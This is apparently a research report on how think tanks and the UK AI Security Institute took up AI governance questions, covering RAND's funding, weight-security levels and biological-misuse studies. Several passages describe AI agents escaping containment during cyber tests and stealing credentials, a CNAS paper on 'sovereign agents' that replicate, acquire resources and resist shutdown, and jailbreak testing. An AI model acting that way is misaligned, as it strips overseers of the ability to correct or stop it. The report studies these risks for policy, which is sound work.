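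The Carnegie Endowment, a century-old foreign policy institution, has worked on questions close to the agenda's section on international political economy. A September 2026 paper (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) dealt with AI sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the AI it relies on. Some scholars think complete sovereignty is an illusion because the idea overlooks the physical infrastructure that AI needs, and they see resilience to outside shocks as a more realistic aim. This paper and the study of CnAISDA are the clearest evidence of Carnegie's interest, but on their own they don't make it a partial home for that section of the agenda.

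IST, a non-profit that also works on ransomware and nuclear communications, has a more visible programme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Giving Tuesday 2026* (2026) lists initiatives on AI risk reduction, chip export controls and recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI). Mariami Tkeshelashvili leads the risk reduction work, and her team published a report on loss of control in February 2026. IST therefore shows three of the four signs of uptake. The fourth, proof of funding for more than a year, is missing, and the page listing its programmes is an appeal for donations.

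### "Sovereign Agents"

In late October 2026, CNAS published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. It is the clearest example of an older think tank adopting one of the agenda's stranger-sounding worries. Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post by an AI agent, summarises the paper's argument and quotes from it.

CNAS researchers distinguish two kinds of AI agent that operate outside human control. A "persistent" agent pursues a fixed goal that it could finish, while a "sovereign" agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. To be sovereign, an agent must be able to keep its model and computing power running and to revise its own goals. Five further abilities make it much harder to deal with: acquiring resources, spreading copies of itself, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself.

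The loss of control might be irreversible because each of these abilities makes an agent harder to shut down. If an agent depends on a single company's servers, the company can switch it off. If it can pay for replacement machines, cutting off one host only delays it. If many copies on different machines can coordinate, defenders have to find nearly all of them, and any that survive can start again. The paper calls the result "proliferation with no kill switch" and says that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."

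The CNAS paper's main evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and stole passwords and access keys. The paper classifies these agents as persistent, not sovereign, and treats the incidents as warning shots.

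In early September, *on the loose*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, had already drawn a similar distinction between "rogue" and "sovereign" agents. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing power, as they would have if they had been trying to survive. So the summer's evidence that agents can break into systems is strong, but there is little evidence that they are motivated to survive. The argument doesn't depend on that motive arising by accident, though, because a person could give an agent the goal of surviving and release it. The CNAS proposal that Congress hold people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm seems intended for this possibility.

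They also ask AI companies to test for sovereign agents, build isolated test environments and develop kill switches, and they want lawmakers to require companies to report incidents. For the wider defence, they propose a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, which brought companies together in 2009 to fight a computer worm.

Some of this repeats the 2023 survey. Respondents then strongly supported reporting safety incidents (1.7), and three years later CNAS was still asking lawmakers to require it. Respondents supported testing models for dangerous capabilities (1.9) more than containing them (1.3), but in 2026 those tests needed better containment than several companies had.

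CNAS now works on a problem close to Dafoe's worry about superhuman systems, though a sovereign agent need not be superhuman. Some of this work predates the summer's news. In March 2026, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on the security of AI agents. All three belonged to a named CNAS programme on technology and national security, so the item has staff and output there. The funding is less certain. The donor organisation Founders Pledge paid for *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, an AI report from CNAS (2025), but that supported only one report. On the four signs, CNAS counts as a partial home for the item, and probably close to a full one.

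This question could plausibly have reached CNAS from GovAI. Egan wrote her 2023 paper on computing power with Heim at GovAI, and Anderljung is an adjunct expert at CNAS. Neither link shows that anyone at CNAS took the question from the agenda.

### New words for old questions

The older think tanks have fitted AI into the categories that national security readers already have for most dangers. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the February report from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrowed "indications and warning" from military intelligence, where analysts watch for signs of an attack, and set out warning levels for AI. At Level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures don't work. The institute presented this approach as an answer to people who regard loss of control as close to science fiction. RAND's *Strengthening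 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* treats the same danger as a matter for emergency planners.

The nuclear scholar Ankit Panda went furthest, in a personal newsletter. Strategists have long worried about "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party deliberately sets two nuclear-armed states against each other for its own gain. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) linked this worry to AI that answers to no one. The argument is speculative, and Panda asks readers to humour him, but a nuclear strategist can follow it without accepting any claims about superintelligence.

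This rewording gives officials tasks they can assign, such as watching for warning signs or writing an emergency plan, whereas few would know what to do with a question about the values of superhuman machines. It has also helped the subject reach many more people. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) appeared in 13 languages. In October 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) described a meeting about a survey of national security practitioners that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had run with the Future of Life Institute. Old and new think tanks now work together. IST reported that Steven Kelly, one of its staff, had travelled to China in spring 2026 to discuss AI with Karson Elmgren of IAPS and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network.

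One drawback of the new wording is that it directs attention to the moment when control fails. Dafoe also asked what safety costs and whether competition would lead companies to skimp on it. Those questions are harder to put to defence officials, who are often trying to adopt AI faster. In 2026 CNAS published *Behind the Front Line*, on near-term opportunities to use AI agents across the Department of War. That work is consistent with warning about sovereign agents, but someone has to ask whether it makes the danger from them more likely.

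Researchers also disagree about what "loss of control" means. RAND uses the term when human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The summer's escapes arguably qualify. For CNAS, irreversible loss of control requires an agent that sustains itself, and none of the summer's incidents met that standard. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect people to lose control gradually, as AI gains influence over society, the economy and decisions. A law that required companies to report any loss of control could therefore cover several incidents a year or none, depending on which definition it used.

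## How did RAND build a frontier AI security programme after 2023?

RAND built a centre for frontier AI, while CNAS, Carnegie and the Institute for Security and Technology covered the subject a few reports at a time. RAND is a non-profit research organisation that grew out of American military planning after the Second World War, and most of its clients are government agencies. From 2023 it hired AI researchers, published two influential studies and started a joint project to test frontier models. Most of this began with a new president and a series of gifts he could spend as he liked.

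### Matheny's route to RAND

Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, came to technology policy from public health. He was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard that scientists had made the polio virus in a test tube. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'*, some of his colleagues had spent decades wiping out smallpox, and it now seemed a matter of time before someone could rebuild that virus in a basement. He started reading about biotechnology and risk, and kept coming across the name of Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range strategy. Matheny emailed him, and Marshall suggested a meeting.

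Matheny worked for Oxford University and the World Bank, among others, before joining the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for American spy agencies. He later became IARPA's director. In 2018 Congress put him on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He founded CSET the next year and left it for the White House, where he served from March 2021 to June 2022. He held three posts there, including coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. He became RAND's president in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a summary he gave to Congress.

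Matheny was worrying about engineered viruses long before Dafoe drafted his agenda, so RAND's later work on them can be explained without it. Matheny brought RAND a long-standing interest in catastrophic risk, experience of running a research agency, and a funder who had already backed him once.

### Money without a client

RAND mostly does commissioned research, which an outside organisation pays for and defines. US federal agencies supplied 92% of its American contract and grant revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, a 2023 interview with Jordan Schneider, Matheny said that the sponsor usually owns the question and RAND owns the results. He said RAND often tells sponsors that they are asking the wrong question, and he thought it persuaded them perhaps a third of the time.

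This works well if an agency already wants an answer. In early 2023, few agencies had a budget for research on how a foreign government might steal a frontier model. RAND says in *How We're Funded* that it relies on philanthropy for questions that may be too big, too complex or too new for its clients.

Open Philanthropy funded RAND with unusually few restrictions. Its gifts were "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion", so it didn't commission a particular study, and Matheny decided which parts of RAND would get the money. Open Philanthropy still knew roughly what it was funding. It filed the first gift under risks from advanced AI and described the two programmes Matheny had picked. It was relying on his judgement, which it had good reason to think was close to its own, and it said his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed it.

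| Date | Gift | How Matheny allocated it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5m | A technology policy training programme; a research fund on emerging technology and security |
| October 2023 | $10.5m | The same two uses, plus RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5m | The training programme and the research fund |
| August 2024 | $6m | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
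| May 2025 | $2.5m | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| Total | $27m | |

Not all of this $27 million was for AI. Matheny split two gifts four ways. Together they come to $13 million, nearly half the total, and neither Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* nor Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* gives the shares. Some of that money paid for a graduate school and for research on China. The research fund covers emerging technology in general, including AI. Only the August 2024 gift went entirely to the centre that did RAND's AI policy work, according to Open Philanthropy.

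The total also leaves out some of the funder's gifts to RAND. Two of the notices mention support in July 2024 that isn't in the table. This is almost certainly the $5 million gift that Open Philanthropy lists elsewhere, which was also divided among several initiatives. Including it brings the total to $32 million. A separate gift of $14 million, also at Matheny's discretion, went to biosecurity and came from the funder's biosecurity budget. In September 2025 the funder gave another $10 million over three years for testing AI models, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which reproduces the notice. With these two gifts, the total is $56 million.

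Four of the five gifts in the table fell in RAND's 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and they amount to only about 2% of its revenue for those years. That revenue, including investment gains, was $510.7 million in 2024 and $555.7 million in 2025.

But most of that revenue was already committed to research questions set by others, so donations are a fairer comparison. Open Philanthropy's gifts dated within RAND's 2024 fiscal year (October 2023 to September 2024), including the July one, add up to $24 million. RAND recorded $32.7 million in contributions that year. Open Philanthropy probably gave well over half of that, though the true share is uncertain because RAND may have booked some of the gifts in another year or under another heading. The share must have fallen afterwards, as contributions nearly tripled to $96.7 million in 2025.

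RAND had wanted more donors before Matheny arrived. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners* describes a $400 million fundraising campaign by RAND, which had not relied much on philanthropy before. In his interview with Schneider, Matheny said that RAND perhaps had more unconstrained money in absolute terms than in its famous early years, and he gave foundations much of the credit.

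### From two centres to one

RAND had a technology and security policy centre by September 2023, when the centre's director, Jeff Alstott, testified to a Senate subcommittee. A second centre, named after the biologist Matthew Meselson, dealt mainly with biological threats. RAND also advertised a Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, probably the training programme that the gifts supported. Fellows spent about 20% of their time on analysis for officials and chose how to spend the rest, which gave them a rare chance to study questions that no agency was paying for.

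The two centres have since given way to the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND lists eight research areas for it:

- *AI security*: protecting frontier systems from theft and attack, and planning for what AI can do in cyberattacks.
- *Compute*: how much computing power frontier AI needs, and how governments can use it as a policy tool.
- *AI and biotechnology*: what AI adds to the risk of biological misuse.
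- *Bioresilience*: detecting and containing outbreaks.
- *Mirror biology*: how to avoid creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might endanger all other living things.
- *Energy*: the power that AI requires.
- *Technology policy and governance*: legal and policy options.
- *AI analysts*: building AI systems that can do the centre's own research.

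Two of the areas, compute and capability testing, are close to the part of Dafoe's agenda on assessing AI progress. Three are mainly about biology, which Dafoe barely discussed. As at CSET, no area covers values or ideal institutions. RAND does have people working on international competition, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* lists a report on the race to artificial general intelligence and another by Michael Vermeer on technical options for countering a rogue AI, both from around late 2025. These are recognisably Dafoe's subjects, but RAND has studied arms races since the 1950s and could have reached them without him.

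CAST says that much of its research is "independently initiated and supported by donors". This is unusual at RAND, which says that client and grantmaker requests largely drive its choice of topics.

### Could a chatbot help plan a biological attack?

RAND's first well-known AI study under Matheny was about biological attacks, the danger that had changed his career. In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had asked twelve teams of three to play malicious non-state groups. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to plan an attack based on one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team could use only the internet, while two others could also use a language model (a different one for each team). Experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility.

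The teams with language models did not produce significantly better plans. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk, and that the models' answers mostly matched what people could find online. An interim report in October 2023 had sounded more alarming because it described models giving guidance that might help someone plan an attack. Both reports can be right, since a model may produce worrying guidance that adds little to what people could find with a search engine.

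The design could only have detected a large effect, because each group had four teams and people differ a lot in how well they plan. The exercise also tested planning on paper, not the laboratory work of making a pathogen. Readers could reasonably conclude that there was no measurable change in 2023, but not that chatbots don't help.

Later models put the 2023 result in doubt. In 2025 two other RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that three models released in 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They thought companies' safety tests had relied too heavily on the assumption that such work takes hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that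 the model would give people with basic technical training significant help with biological weapons. This was a precaution, and it did not settle whether good instructions are enough for a novice in a laboratory.

### Canary

A test that takes months and applies to one generation of models must be repeated, which requires a standing programme. Canary, which CAST runs with the non-profit METR, is RAND's attempt at one. METR mainly tests whether AI systems can act autonomously, while RAND concentrates on misuse. In October 2024, donors organised by the conference organisation TED gave the project about $38 million. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, which would leave some $21 million for RAND. The $10 million from Open Philanthropy may overlap with this, so the two amounts can't safely be added.

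The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) describes three kinds of work: developing better evaluation methods, testing systems for dangerous capabilities, and sharing the findings with policymakers and other researchers. When the donors announced the grant, METR and RAND had already tested models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK AI Safety Institute was using METR's open-source software, and its predecessor had hired RAND.

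Canary's goal is to make it possible, by 2027, for any new AI system to undergo rigorous safety evaluation before release. Canary can supply a method and people to apply it, but it can't make a company hand over a model early or delay a release because of a bad result. Matheny says in RAND's *Canary* that this is the first RAND project to assess frontier systems "while still in development". Such assessments depend on developers continuing to give RAND access.

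Even so, Canary decides RAND's grade on one agenda item, testing what AI adds to misuse. Discretionary gifts with no stated term are weak evidence of lasting commitment, because a president can move the money next year. Canary, by contrast, has a name, staff at two organisations and, if Longterm Wiki's copy of the notice is accurate, three years of funding. Together with the published studies of biological misuse, it gives RAND all four signs of uptake, so RAND counts as a full home for this item.

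### Five levels of security for model weights

A frontier model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests and monitoring users. In May 2024 Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, including Alstott, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how such a theft might happen and how to prevent it.

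Nevo and colleagues drew on published reports of attacks and interviews with experts to describe 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing an employee or planting someone in the company. Since no defence stops every attacker, they sorted attackers into five classes by budget and defined a security level for each. A company reaches a level when it can probably stop most attempts by that class of attacker.

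| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1m |
| 4 | A capable state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10m |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1bn |

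The scale makes claims about security specific enough to dispute. A company that says it has reached level 3 is claiming it could stop most criminal gangs, and an outside team can try to prove it wrong. For each level, the study recommends measures such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, sharply reducing the number of staff with access, and hiring outsiders to attempt a theft. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would require help from governments.

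The weakest part of the scale is probably the line between levels 4 and 5. Outsiders rarely learn how much a state has spent on an operation, and the most successful thefts may never be discovered, so a company could be wrong about its level for years. The scale also ranks people and organisations, but the intruders in the escapes of summer 2026 were AI agents. Some of the same defences would help against an agent, but the table doesn't show how many people or dollars an agent is equivalent to.

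Others quickly took up RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind used them in its February 2025 safety framework to state how well it should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. In March 2025 a draft of the EU's Code of Practice set RAND's level 3 as the minimum for developers of the riskiest models. The final version left more to the companies. It kept the study's basic idea by requiring them to state what kinds of attacker they are defending against, but dropped the numbered levels. RAND (2025) listed its security framework among the highlights of its 2024 annual report. In October 2025 Ian Mitch and colleagues at RAND followed the framework with a report on governance approaches to securing frontier AI.

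RAND published its study on preventing model theft two months before Reuel and colleagues included the problem among the open problems in their July 2024 research agenda.

### The executive order and the donors

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section directed NIST, the US standards agency, to develop safety standards. It also required companies building very powerful models to report their training plans, safety test results and measures for protecting model weights. RAND was studying the protection of model weights at the time.

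That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the order. The best-known attack on RAND's role was a letter to Matheny the following September from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz wrote, citing Politico, that Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order, and that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, mainly for the fourth section. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had given the Senate six weeks before it was signed.

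Everyone agrees that RAND contributed text or advice, but they disagree about how much. Alstott's testimony is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials were already working on the order when he testified. He may have been recommending measures they had already decided on or that RAND had already suggested to them.

Cruz also argued that RAND was serving AI companies and their investors. He cited the $16 million RAND received from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and Matheny's seat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. The seat was a conflict of interest while Matheny held it, but the letter was out of date, since Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz also named Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND who had been on OpenAI's board. She is weak evidence for his argument because she had voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive and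 lost her seat soon afterwards.

Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, although there was a financial link. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The article also reports that Matheny, while in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

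Journalists also objected. Two weeks before the order, Lazzaro (2023) urged readers of Fortune's AI newsletter to look at the commercial motives behind regulation. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented RAND as part of a wider effort by effective altruists to influence the government.

RAND says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays. In *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, as in its other donor-supported work, it adds that the findings don't necessarily reflect donors' preferences. The biological exercise gives these claims some support. RAND had taken $16 million from a funder worried about catastrophic AI risks, but less than three months after the order it published a study that found no measurable increase in biological risk.

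But that defends only RAND's answers, and a donor can also have a great deal of influence through the questions it funds. Open Philanthropy's money let RAND take up questions that its government clients were not yet paying for, and by the time the White House wanted advice on them, RAND had staff with proposals ready. The Washington Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, so nobody needs to give instructions. Critics can fairly object that this gets one wealthy family's worries studied before everyone else's. There is much less evidence for the stronger charge that the order was written for Anthropic's benefit. The order imposed reporting duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors, and critics would have to show that these duties hurt smaller rivals more.

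The order didn't last long enough to test that. In April 2024 two RAND researchers, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, warned that a new president could overturn it and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress did not act, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

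## How did a British taskforce become the AI Security Institute, and what did it take from the agendas?

At RAND, donors funded research on questions that government agencies weren't yet asking. In 2023 the British government hired its own researchers to study some of those questions. Those researchers now work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as the world's largest government team doing research on AI safety and security.

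### From one researcher to over a hundred

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. At that point ministers mostly wanted Britain to build and adopt its own large AI models, provided they were safe. By September, when it renamed itself the Frontier AI Taskforce, its stated mission was to build a research team that could evaluate risk from the most advanced models (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop these tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

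Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. The department that housed it had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later Hogarth reported that the team had over 50 years of collective experience in frontier AI, up from Rajkumar's three, though a handful of senior people could account for most of that total. He had recruited from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety groups that summer. The leading companies had promised the taskforce deep access to their models, and outside partners, including RAND and ARC Evals (now METR), had agreed to help.

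Political backing probably explains much of the speed. Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and his director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from the Prime Minister's private office. The taskforce still had to follow the Treasury's ordinary spending rules, but the government was keen for it to grow. FHI had lacked that support at Oxford and declined even though it was well funded.

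Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. At the summit, eleven countries and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Jade Leung, formerly of GovAI, was its chief technology officer, and it had released Inspect, free software for running evaluations.

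In October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience at Imperial College London that AISI had "over a hundred" technical experts (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Later that month the government gave AISI an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which is more than the taskforce's starting budget.

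AISI has also outlasted the people who started it. Adam Beaumont was its director by the end of 2025 and Henry de Zoete by September 2026. A Conservative prime minister founded it, and a Labour one, Andy Burnham, credited him with it in Parliament. CSET also continued after Matheny left, but AISI had to survive a change of government as well.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

The institute changed its name on 14 February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

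The work had leaned towards security from the start, although some people read the change of name as a retreat from AI safety. Three of the seven members of the taskforce's first advisory board were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute's first published tests, run in April 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of models' safeguards, and autonomous behaviour. The institute kept all four areas after the change of name. The clearest addition was work on crime, which AISI does with the Home Office and the police.

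The new name would make it harder for AISI to take on problems such as unfair decisions by algorithms or people's gradual loss of control over their lives. "Safety" could have been stretched to cover these, but a "security" institute would need to explain why it was working on them.

### The research agenda of May 2025

Three months after the change of name, AISI published an agenda of its own. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk domains:

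- *Cyber misuse*: people using AI to carry out or support cyberattacks.
- *Dual-use science*: AI that is good enough at science to help with both medicines and weapons.
- *Criminal misuse*: AI that helps with fraud and other crimes.
- *Autonomous systems*: AI that takes harmful actions without meaningful human oversight, or that escalates out of control after someone misuses it.
- *Societal resilience*: risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and society.
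- *Human influence*: AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people.

Unlike Dafoe, AISI sets priorities, and it publishes its criteria. It favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced models make worse, and solutions that a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver. The agenda deliberately gives no details on dual-use science, and AISI says the sensitivity of its work prevents it from publishing all its methods and objectives.

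Much of the agenda is about measurement. For cyber, AISI had built more than 80 automated tests of increasing difficulty, up to tasks that need roughly an expert's skill. Staff can run these quickly before a model's release, but automated tests tend not to reveal the most a model can do. AISI therefore also uses what it calls expert probing, in which cyber and AI specialists work together with the model on open-ended problems to find out how little human help it needs.

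In any kind of test, poor prompting can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. One team at AISI works on getting the best possible performance out of models before testing them, and another works on the statistics and design of the tests. AISI also planned to compare what less skilled people can do with a model to what they can do with only the internet, much as RAND had done for biological attacks.

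AISI's test for criminal misuse is simpler. Staff send a model a large set of requests for help with crimes, and a second model grades each reply as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial one. AISI acknowledges that the test covers only text and single questions, and that it measures whether a model complies, not how much its answer would help a criminal.

For autonomous systems, researchers borrow methods from industries that have long had to think about rare disasters. Nuclear and aviation engineers use fault trees, which start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that would have to occur first. AISI similarly splits a worrying capability into smaller ones and writes tasks to test each one. Its benchmark for whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet had 50 such tasks.

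The agenda covers mitigations as well as this measurement. AISI tells developers where their models fail to refuse criminal requests, and it studies how to give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, for example by controlling who gets access to a capability. It also researches how to control AI systems.

AISI expects its research to have an effect in three ways, all of which rely on others to act. It informs governments and their security agencies, mainly in Britain and the United States. It turns findings into best practices, standards and protocols that countries and companies can share. And it acts as an independent technical partner to AI companies, testing their models and suggesting fixes.

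### What survived from 2018

AISI's agenda overlaps with six of the nine parts of Dafoe's, and slightly with a seventh. In nearly every case, it covers only one piece of the question Dafoe raised.

| Part of the 2018 agenda | What AISI's agenda takes up | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mapping technical possibilities | Future capabilities that would defeat current safety measures | Whether many powerful capabilities will arrive together |
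| 2. Assessing AI progress | Measuring capabilities | Measuring talent, data and computing power by country |
| 3. AI safety | Safeguards and other mitigations | How much safety adds to the cost of development |
| 4. Domestic and mass politics | Persuasion and manipulation | Surveillance and authoritarian power |
| 5. International political economy | Economic effects, as part of societal resilience | Taxing AI and sharing its gains between countries |
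| 6. International security | The balance between attack and defence in cyberspace | Races between countries |
| 7. Values and principles | Nothing | The whole part |
| 8. Institutions and mechanisms | Standards and protocols | Bodies strong enough to enforce them |
| 9. Positive visions | Nothing | The whole part |

AISI mostly took up the agendas' questions that experiments can answer. On mass politics, it studied persuasion rather than surveillance, and published an experiment with more than 76,000 participants in *Science*. Researchers can show people a model's arguments and measure whether they change their minds, but nobody can run that kind of test on the future of dictatorship. AISI also works closely with the intelligence agencies, which would make it an awkward place to ask whether AI will make governments too powerful, though it has never given that as a reason for its choice.

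The same narrowing happened to one of the taskforce's first partners, the Collective Intelligence Project. This non-profit develops new ways of governing technology for the common good, which puts it closer to Dafoe's third cluster than any other group the taskforce named in 2023. Its two founders had worked on institutions and collective choice, but they joined the taskforce on secondment to develop tests of frontier models, called "social evaluations".

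AISI's criteria explain most of the other omissions. The question of how groups with conflicting values can agree on common principles doesn't become more urgent with each new model, and few people would want a government laboratory to settle it. The omission of the cost of safety is harder to explain, because the subject matters to national security and companies have figures that a technical partner could ask for.

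There is modest evidence that the 2018 agenda influenced any of this. The closest match is probably the balance between attack and defence, which Garfinkel and Dafoe had modelled at GovAI and which AISI planned to study for AI-assisted cyberattacks. But strategists have argued about that balance for decades. The taskforce gave its own reason for working on measurement, which was the need for a neutral tester. Some influence is likely because of people like Leung, though they may have brought a habit of thinking about frontier risks more than any particular question.

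### What the tests have found

AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. The report covers cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had by then tested more than 30 advanced models.

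Models were completing apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. AISI's testers found "universal jailbreaks" in every system they tested. These are methods of getting round a model's safeguards that work on many kinds of harmful request. The time testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two models released six months apart. That is a real improvement against casual misuse, but it helps much less against a determined group willing to spend a day on the work.

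AISI also worked with companies to find vulnerabilities. Its tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens, which the developers could then fix. AISI and the security firm Grey Swan found 62,000 in AI agents. These counts are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how many attempts people make and what they count as a separate vulnerability.

The cyber results have since become more worrying. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. The minister repeated the finding to Parliament in September in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). At that rate, models limited to one-hour tasks would be completing tasks of about five hours a year later, and an annual report would be badly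 out of date before the next one appeared.

These results support the grade of full home for measuring capabilities, but testing carries its own risks. In the summer of 2026, AISI was among the organisations whose agents took actions their operators had not intended. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated, published its findings and began tightening its test environments. Narayan told Parliament that existing best practice would almost certainly have prevented all the summer's incidents. If so, a remedy is already available, but the incident reflects poorly on AISI, a government institute that helps to develop best practice.

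### Access on request

AISI has no legal right to examine models, so it can test them before release only if companies agree, and for nearly three years they generally did. According to Westminster Brief, ministers told the Commons in May 2026 that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including with Anthropic on Mythos.

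That September, Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1, which it released only to some American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

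*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said that the US government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access, unless companies had always shown their models to the US government first.

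The request made some sense. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, a government will want to repair its own software before more people have the model, even people in a friendly country. The US also has its own testing body, CAISI, and the White House had asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban. But a delay can still defeat the purpose of AISI's tests, which are most useful while a developer can still change the model. If the company releases the model as soon as the American review ends, AISI gets it too late for that.

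On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, and The Straits Times carried Reuters' account of the news in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The two newspaper reports are 17 days apart, but the restriction may well have lasted longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before anyone reported the request.

Beaumont wrote in 2025 that developers kept working with AISI because its evaluations were rigorous, reproducible and based on real-world risk. That may be true, but the dispute shows that good evaluations were not enough to keep AISI's access. Its tests had not become any worse by September 2026, and it lost access because a government that was neither the tester nor the developer objected.

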